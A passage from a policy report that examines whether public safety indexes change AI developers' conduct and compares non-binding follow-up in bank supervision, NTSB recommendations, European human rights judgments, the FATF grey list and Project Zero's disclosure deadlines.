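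The researchers still had some influence over the companies they scored. They sent each company a draft score in late summer 2025. Companies then clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The scores rose within weeks, so a new law or a change of management is unlikely to explain the increase. A company's score also depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering the researchers, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

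The index also seems to have influenced what companies disclose about protecting model weights. The assessment of the 2023 White House pledges found no public evidence on the subject from most signatories at the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the disclosures. The two studies assessed different companies on different questions, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks.

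### Delivery on the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had the clearer task of publishing a safety framework by February 2025. If METR's count of twelve frameworks that December was complete, at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline.

xAI was six months late with its full version, but Z.ai has done worse. The Institute asked it in July 2025 to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, and asked again for a published framework in December and in July 2026. By then the company was well over a year past the deadline. It had meanwhile done other things the Institute wanted, such as answering the survey and letting outside testers publish their results without censorship. So Z.ai wasn't ignoring the Institute, but three public requests still did not produce the framework.

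The panel slightly raised the grades of companies that had no framework but had signed relevant safety commitments, though one expert dismissed those signatures as generic. Anyone checking whether companies delivered should give no points for a signature after the deadline, because by then the company has either produced the promised document or broken its commitment.

Counting published frameworks also misses later changes to them. The four developers that weakened their pause pledges still count as having delivered because they still have frameworks. A better record would include the first published version of each framework and every later change to its main commitments, marked as making the commitment stronger or weaker.

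### Whether the scoring caused the changes

Raji and Buolamwini could compare the companies named in the first facial analysis audit with two that it had left out. The publishers of these indexes have no similar comparison group because they score most of the leading developers. The companies they leave out, such as Apple, differ too much from OpenAI and Google to show what those two would have done without a public score.

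Other pressures also increased during the same period, and the Institute's index probably did not cause Google DeepMind to extend its framework to harmful manipulation. The Institute praised the extension in July 2026 but had not put it among its main recommendations to the company in December. Wan and colleagues had already connected the addition to the EU's Code of Practice, which lists manipulation as a systemic risk. The Institute itself noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

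It is also hard to attribute every change to the law. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored an average of 11 points higher in the 2025 transparency index than those that had not. But signing was voluntary, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues thought the Code was too recent to have affected their results.

Meta's improvement has at least three possible causes. The Institute had told Meta to test its models more thoroughly and to answer the survey, and it did both. Meta was also facing new legal duties, and the panel noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. New managers might have used the index to decide what to fix first, in which case the index and the change in leadership would both have contributed. Researchers could ask Meta's employees, who are the only people who would know.

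Press coverage can prompt the same changes as an index. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy before the July 2025 edition, but only after journalists revealed that it had made departing employees sign highly restrictive agreements not to criticise the company. The Institute then used OpenAI's policy as the standard for other companies. Anthropic's decision to publish its own policy is better evidence of the index's influence, because the company acted on a specific request and had told the Institute in advance that it would. But Anthropic might have had other reasons, and three companies that received the same request did not comply.

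The publishers could make their influence easier to measure by keeping a core set of indicators unchanged for several years and, when they change the scoring rules, scoring one edition under both the old and new rules. They could also score what companies disclose separately from what outsiders have tested, so that a company that only discloses more would raise only its disclosure score.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. The Institute could draft 30 recommendations of similar difficulty, publish 15 chosen at random, and withhold the other 15 until the next edition. If companies carried out six of the published recommendations and two of the unpublished ones, the difference could easily be luck. If the same rates held over four editions, with 24 of 60 against 8 of 60, luck would be a poor explanation. The Institute would have to leave any gap that put people in danger out of the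 experiment, since a company should hear about that immediately. But a missing whistleblowing policy or an undocumented test could reasonably wait six months.

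## How non-binding follow-up has worked in other fields

Researchers would need several years to run that experiment on AI companies, but other fields already have long records of what happens to known faults when the people checking on them cannot punish delay or rarely do so.

### US bank supervision

When Federal Reserve examiners find a weakness at a bank, they record it as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more serious, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank sends back a plan, carries it out and submits evidence that it has fixed the weakness, and the examiners decide whether to close the finding. A bank that needs more time must ask in writing and give its reasons, new dates and interim milestones. *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, describes these steps.

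Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former member of the Fed's board, points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that a bank examiner's written finding has no immediate consequences in itself. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, examiners can lower its rating, which may raise its deposit insurance premiums, or move to an informal agreement, a formal order or a fine. Open findings can also make it harder for a bank to add branches or buy another bank, according to American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*. Tarullo thinks banks may fix problems much more diligently when they want a merger approved.

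For much of its history, the federal agency that charters national banks could do little to a reckless bank except close it, which was usually too drastic. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and expanded the use of fines in 1978, giving examiners graduated penalties of the kind Ayres and Braithwaite later recommended.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Graduated penalties help only if someone imposes them. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money.

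The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Fed's review, published that April. The table shows how many findings examiners had issued, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog.

| Year | Matters requiring attention | Matters requiring immediate attention | Findings on liquidity or risk management |
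|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023, to March | 0 | 1 | 0 |

That makes 68 findings in a little over five years. If both counts cover the same findings, the bank had closed at least 37 of them. Judged by its closure rate, it would have appeared to have fixed more than half its faults, but it still had serious weaknesses in managing liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand.

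The examiners had noticed some of those weaknesses. But Tarullo argues that they focused on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much cash it could raise in a run. When the bank's models gave unfavourable results, it changed the assumptions, and the examiners did not react quickly or firmly. They began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

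GAO blamed part of the delay on vague instructions. The Fed gave examiners ten factors to consider before escalating, including the number of open findings, but did not say how many open findings should lead to escalation. Fed officials replied that fixed criteria would leave examiners less room to judge each bank on its circumstances. That is a reasonable concern, but examiners could keep their discretion and still be required to explain, after a set time, why they have not escalated. The Fed agreed to GAO's recommendation that it clarify its procedures and include measurable criteria.

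In August 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had supervised Signature Bank, adopted a rule for serious findings that are still open at the end of an examination cycle. Examiners must either consider enforcement or explain in writing why they don't recommend it. Signature had failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, with some liquidity recommendations still open from 2018. Under the new rule, its examiners would have had to consider escalating in 2019, whereas the FDIC actually took enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

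GAO's *Bank Supervision: Prompt and Forceful Regulatory Actions Needed* reported a similar problem in 1991. Troubled banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, and regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. The comparison isn't a fair experiment, since regulators choose which banks to treat severely, but the same complaint has persisted for more than thirty years.

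GAO can only make recommendations. In November 2024, it reported that the FDIC had no central system for tracking the FDIC's own recommendations to banks and no formal meetings where examiners and managers discussed whether to escalate. In May 2025, GAO was still urging the FDIC to act on its advice about such meetings, according to Reg Report's *Agency urged to follow up in recommendations on bank supervision, blockchain* (2025).

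### Why examiners hold back

Tarullo doubts that most examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there, since a bank has more use for a rigorous employee than a compliant one. He thinks their careers inside the agency matter more. Senior officials set a list of priorities, and an examiner who works through it is safe from criticism. One who spends weeks on an unlisted danger may neglect the list, and if superiors reject the concern, the bank may learn that it can ignore that examiner. Over the years Tarullo asked supervisors about this, in what he admits was an unscientific survey. They generally told him that a failure is unlikely and far off, while the consequences of departing from the agency's priorities are immediate.

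Complaints about bank examiners also come mostly from banks that find them too strict. A bank can appeal to senior officials or a friendly member of Congress, but outsiders can rarely see that an examiner is too lenient, because findings are confidential and a weak loan or risk model may do no damage until the economy worsens. Officials supervising AI companies would face similar pressures, because developers could easily complain about a delayed release while the public knew nothing about a neglected safeguard.

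Tarullo acknowledges that studying failed banks makes supervision look worse than it is, because the banks that examiners saved don't get reports written about them. Broader studies are more encouraging. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Fed district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in districts that have bigger ones. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is better evidence than a closure rate because it measures how the banks behaved, though it doesn't show which part of supervision was responsible.

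### Faster closure with fewer checks

In July 2026, the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General reported on how examiners followed up 15 findings at large banks. Six came from annual reviews that compared several banks. Examiners took several months to close five of those six after the banks submitted their evidence, often waiting until the next annual review. If a repair had failed, the fault could have worsened in the meantime. The inspector general chose the 15 findings by judgement, so they can't be used to reliably estimate a rate for all large banks. The tracking system was so limited that when a senior officer asked how long examiners took to check repairs, staff had to collect the answer by hand.

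Since October 2025, Fed examiners have tested repairs themselves only where a bank's internal audit department has an unsatisfactory rating. At other banks, they review the internal auditors' work for completeness and quality. This should shorten the wait for examiners to confirm a repair, but mainly because they do less checking. They assess internal audit departments only about once every three years, so a good rating could be out of date when they rely on it.

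In early 2026, the Fed also told staff to review every open finding and decide whether to keep it open, close it as repaired, downgrade it to a non-binding observation or eliminate it under the new principles. The National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Reports Decline in Open Supervisory Findings Across All Bank Portfolios* (2025) reported that the number of open findings had already fallen at banks of all sizes. The decline came partly from repairs and partly from the decision to focus on material financial risks. If an AI developer's list of safety gaps shrank, that could likewise mean better safeguards or a narrower definition of a gap.

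Some of the changes could help outsiders. According to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*, the agency that supervises national banks has published its manual on these findings for the first time, including how examiners should validate repairs. But Tarullo thinks the overall direction is dangerous. A large bank can now count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are rated deficient. In June 2026, the Supreme Court also let the president dismiss Federal Trade Commission commissioners at will, and Tarullo expects the ruling to weaken the independence of most bank regulators. A federal supervisor for AI could face the same political pressure.

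AI companies could copy the written finding, the formal request for more time and the rule that examiners must justify leaving an old finding open. None of these needs a new licence or a large fine. Tarullo also suggests setting deadlines for senior officials to answer an examiner's request to escalate, and naming the officials involved, so that a request can't be dropped without an answer. Permanent access to the company and the power to refuse something it wants are harder to copy, which is why *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* proposes creating supervisors by law.

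### Transport safety recommendations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make anyone carry out its recommendations. It addresses them to whoever is best placed to act, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or an airline. The Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days and explain any refusal, but companies don't have to answer.

The Board then rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable while the recommendation is open. When it closes a recommendation, it records whether the recipient did what the Board asked, did more, found an acceptable alternative or failed to act. It can also replace a recommendation with a new one. Anyone can search the results in a public database.

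The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 per cent of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Another 1,143 were open on 30 September 2025. The acceptance rate was similar in 1988 (80.5 per cent) and 2008 (82.2 per cent), according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). This steadiness suggests that the earlier rates were also running totals, which would barely move even if recipients had recently become much less cooperative.

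The figures for 2025 alone look similar. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 acceptable closures (88 per cent) and nine unacceptable ones. The Board counts a closure separately for each recipient, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 131 recommendations it issued that year.

An older NTSB list of definitions says that "acceptable" means the recipient's response "indicates" that it has completed the action, so investigators may not have inspected the repair. This can matter a great deal, as with the three recommendations that the Board closed in April 2026 after a fatal seaplane crash. In September 2022, a missing lock ring let part of the plane's tail controls come apart, killing all ten people on board. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics take the part apart, and clarified the assembly instructions. It also told operators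 that certain moisture seals were unapproved and asked them to report any they found.

These are sensible measures, and the Board had asked the manufacturer for better guidance. But closing the recommendation doesn't show that every operator has removed the seals or that mechanics follow the new manual. An AI developer could similarly close a recommendation by sending customers a warning about an unsafe setting, without knowing how many had changed it.

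Recipients also differ in how they respond to recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board had made to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2000. For nearly a quarter of them, the Board had either judged the FAA's response unacceptable and closed the recommendation, or replaced it after a later crash. Some refusals may be right, because an aviation regulator has to weigh costs that the investigators can largely ignore. But when a recommendation was replaced after another crash, the danger had continued while officials considered what to do.

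The best-known delay concerned equipment that automatically stops a train before it can collide or go too fast. The Board first called for it in 1970, after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. Railways objected to the cost, and for decades most lines went without it. In 2008, weeks after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required the equipment on major routes by the end of 2015. Congress later extended the deadline, and railways finished the work in December 2020, about 50 years after the first recommendation. The Board's persistence kept the proposal alive, but it took a law to get the equipment installed.

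The Board also follows up publicly on recent cases. In January 2026, it made 50 recommendations about the previous year's collision between an army helicopter and an airliner in Washington, which killed 67 people. Six months later, Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that recipients must carry out all of them to prevent another such accident.

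AI would benefit from a similar public record, in which an independent body grades each response and any refusal stays visible. But a typical recommendation takes several years to close. A late repair still protects people when an aircraft model may fly for half a century, but an AI model may be out of use before an investigator receives a satisfactory reply. Transport investigators can also examine the wreckage, while no equivalent American body has a right to inspect an AI developer's records after an incident.

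### Human rights judgments in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments, but it often leaves governments to decide how to fix the underlying problem. The Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the Council of Europe's member states, supervises how governments carry out the judgments. A government should submit an action plan within six months of a final judgment, and an action report once it thinks it has finished. The Committee gives "enhanced" supervision to urgent cases and those with deep structural causes, and discusses some of them at quarterly meetings. Charities and national human rights bodies can submit evidence, so the Committee doesn't have to rely on the government's account alone.

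If a government stalls, the Committee can criticise it in increasingly strong public resolutions. Since 2010 it has also been able to ask the Court to rule that a state has failed to obey a judgment. This takes a two-thirds vote, and the Committee used the power only twice in the first fifteen years, both times over a jailed critic of the government. Even this step, the strongest formal one, depends on how much a government minds the pressure. Azerbaijan released Ilgar Mammadov in 2018, months after the Committee began the procedure, but Turkey was still holding Osman Kavala three years after the Court ruled against it in 2022.

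The Committee closed almost 900 cases in 2024 and had about 3,900 pending at the end of the year, according to its annual report. These totals combine "leading" cases, which reveal a new problem such as degrading prison conditions, and "repetitive" cases, which concern other victims of the same problem. The Committee closed a record of about 3,700 cases in 2017, after it began closing many repetitive cases once the victims had received redress. The leading cases stayed open, so the problems themselves may not have been fixed.

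Leading judgments therefore give a better picture of reform. *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* (2024), by the European Implementation Network and Democracy Reporting International, found that EU states had not yet carried out more than 40 per cent of the leading judgments from the previous ten years. These states are among the Council of Europe's richer and more stable members, so poverty alone can't explain the delay.

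The Committee can also close a case after a very small change. In 2005 the Court ruled that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated their rights, but Parliament refused to change the law. The Committee closed the case in 2018 after ministers allowed prisoners temporarily released on licence to vote, which the government expected to affect about 100 people at a time. The British government preserved its relations with the Court, and the Committee disposed of an embarrassing case, but nearly all prisoners still couldn't vote.

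The most useful part of this system for AI is that it separates leading cases from repetitive ones. A developer might patch 50 reported jailbreaks that all exploit the same weakness. If each patch counted as a closure, the record would show 50 successes. A leading entry would stay open until the developer had dealt with the weakness itself. Outside groups should also be able to comment before that entry is closed. But the Committee starts with a court's finding that a state has broken a treaty. Most complaints about AI safeguards have no such ruling, so the developer can keep disputing whether it has to change anything.

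### Monitoring countries for financial crime

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its recommendations are not a treaty, and it can't fine a country that ignores them. Teams of experts from other countries assess each government's laws and how well they work. The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" for increased monitoring, usually after the country's leaders agree to an action plan with target dates. It asks its members to take protective measures against the few countries on a separate "black list".

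Before a country leaves the FATF's grey list, assessors visit to check that its reforms have begun and that the government is likely to sustain them. By its own count, the FATF had publicly listed 108 countries and territories by February 2024 and had removed 84 of them after reforms. Removal isn't always permanent. Panama left the list in 2016 and returned in 2019, and Pakistan left in 2015 and returned in 2018. Both have since left again.

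Banks and investors supply much of the pressure. They may demand more paperwork from customers in a gray-listed country, charge them more or stop doing business there. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that countries listed by the FATF were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing, and traced part of the effect to international banks moving money elsewhere. Her evidence is stronger than a count of countries removed from the list because she compared listed countries with others and adjusted for differences between them. She couldn't adjust for every difference, since the FATF lists countries because of their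 weaknesses, and listed governments may also get more advice and technical help.

Her main outcome is whether a country passes a new law, which it can do without prosecuting anyone under it. The FATF has graded laws and results separately since 2013 for this reason. Its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. Publishing a safety framework is more like passing a law than achieving a result, such as a safeguard stopping a real attack.

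An AI list could gain similar force if large customers, insurers or cloud computing companies agreed in advance to treat listed developers differently. The safety indexes haven't produced such a reaction so far, and investors often reward a company for moving faster. Governments also back the FATF, which makes its judgements harder for a bank to ignore than a campaign group's grade. But the FATF's list can harm people it doesn't target, as when banks cut off charities and migrant workers who send money home. A list of AI developers could similarly hurt small businesses that depend on a listed company's model.

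### Software flaws and fixed publication dates

Project Zero, a team of researchers at Google, looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team reports each flaw privately and normally gives the maker 90 days to release a repair, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes the technical details. The deadlines aren't legally binding, but the maker knows that after publication its customers will ask about the flaw and attackers may read the details.

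Project Zero has adjusted its rules over time. In January 2015, it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk for the sake of a rigid date, and the following month Project Zero introduced a 14-day extension for companies about to release a fix. Since 2021, it has generally waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that users can install the update.

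*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021. Makers had repaired 351 (93 per cent) and declined to fix 14, while the other 11 were still unrepaired. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier, and only one flaw that year went past both the deadline and the extension. Makers' average repair times ranged from 25 days for Linux to 109 for Oracle.

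These are probably the best results in any of the five systems, but the conditions were favourable. Project Zero's researchers can usually prove that a flaw exists without the maker's help, and the maker usually knows how to write a patch. The team also warned that companies may give its reports unusual priority because of the deadline, so the figures don't measure how quickly companies fix flaws reported by less well-known researchers. There is also no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, so nobody can say how much the deadline sped up the fixes.

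Many of the repairs were also too narrow. In the first half of 2022, Project Zero counted 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers had used before a repair was available, and at least nine were variants of flaws that makers had already patched. In some cases, the maker had blocked the attacker's specific route but left the underlying mistake in the code. Anthropic's filter for the Fable 5 jailbreak raised the same worry, that it blocked one route without fixing the underlying weakness.

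A publication date would suit some AI gaps well. A researcher could tell a developer that its promised evaluation is missing, or that a privacy setting doesn't work, and publish the complaint after 90 days. But nobody should publish a prompt that helps people make a biological weapon just because the developer is late. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced flaws within about a week of reporting them, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Researchers could publish similar notices for dangerous AI gaps and send the details only to the developer and a trusted government institute. They would also need legal protection and a channel for their reports.

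### Comparing the results

These success rates can't be ranked because each system counts different things and starts with a selected set of faults. The NTSB writes recommendations after accidents, when recipients may be unusually willing to act, and it may avoid proposing changes that nobody will accept. Project Zero looks for flaws that its researchers can demonstrate. The FATF lists countries with serious weaknesses, which have more room to improve. The most detailed public records of bank supervision come from banks that failed.

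Many closures also rest on documents. The NTSB may accept a revised manual, the Committee of Ministers may accept a government's action report, and Fed examiners may accept the work of a bank's own auditors. These documents may be accurate, but in the terms used earlier for AI gaps, they often show that a repair was reported and only sometimes that it was verified or lasting. None of the five regularly publishes how many closed faults later return.

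| System | Who checks | What happens after delay | Measured result | Evidence of lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Examiners with continuing access, relying increasingly on banks' internal auditors | Lower ratings, obstacles to expansion, then orders or fines, at examiners' discretion | 31 findings open when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023; no public closure rate for all banks | Moderate: closely supervised banks hold less risky loans, but similar supervisory failures recur |
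| NTSB recommendations | Independent accident investigators | An "unacceptable" grade and continued public pressure | 82% of recommendations since 1967 closed as acceptable, as of 2025 | Mixed: some recommendations led to permanent equipment or rules, others only to new guidance |
| Committee of Ministers | Representatives of other governments, with evidence from outside groups | Public resolutions and, very rarely, a return to the Court | Almost 900 cases closed in 2024 and about 3,900 pending; over 40% of EU states' leading judgments from the previous decade still open at the start of that year | Weak to moderate: some closures follow real reform, others a minimal change |
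| FATF | Assessors from other countries, including a visit before removal from the list | Listing, which leads banks and investors to pull back | 84 of 108 listed countries and territories removed by February 2024; listing speeds up new laws | Weak for changed practice: many countries use their laws poorly, and some return to the list |
| Project Zero | Security researchers who can reproduce the flaw | Publication of the technical details | 93% of flaws reported in 2019–2021 repaired; average of 52 days in 2021 | Mixed: patches arrive quickly, but half of the flaws newly exploited in early 2022 were variants of patched ones |
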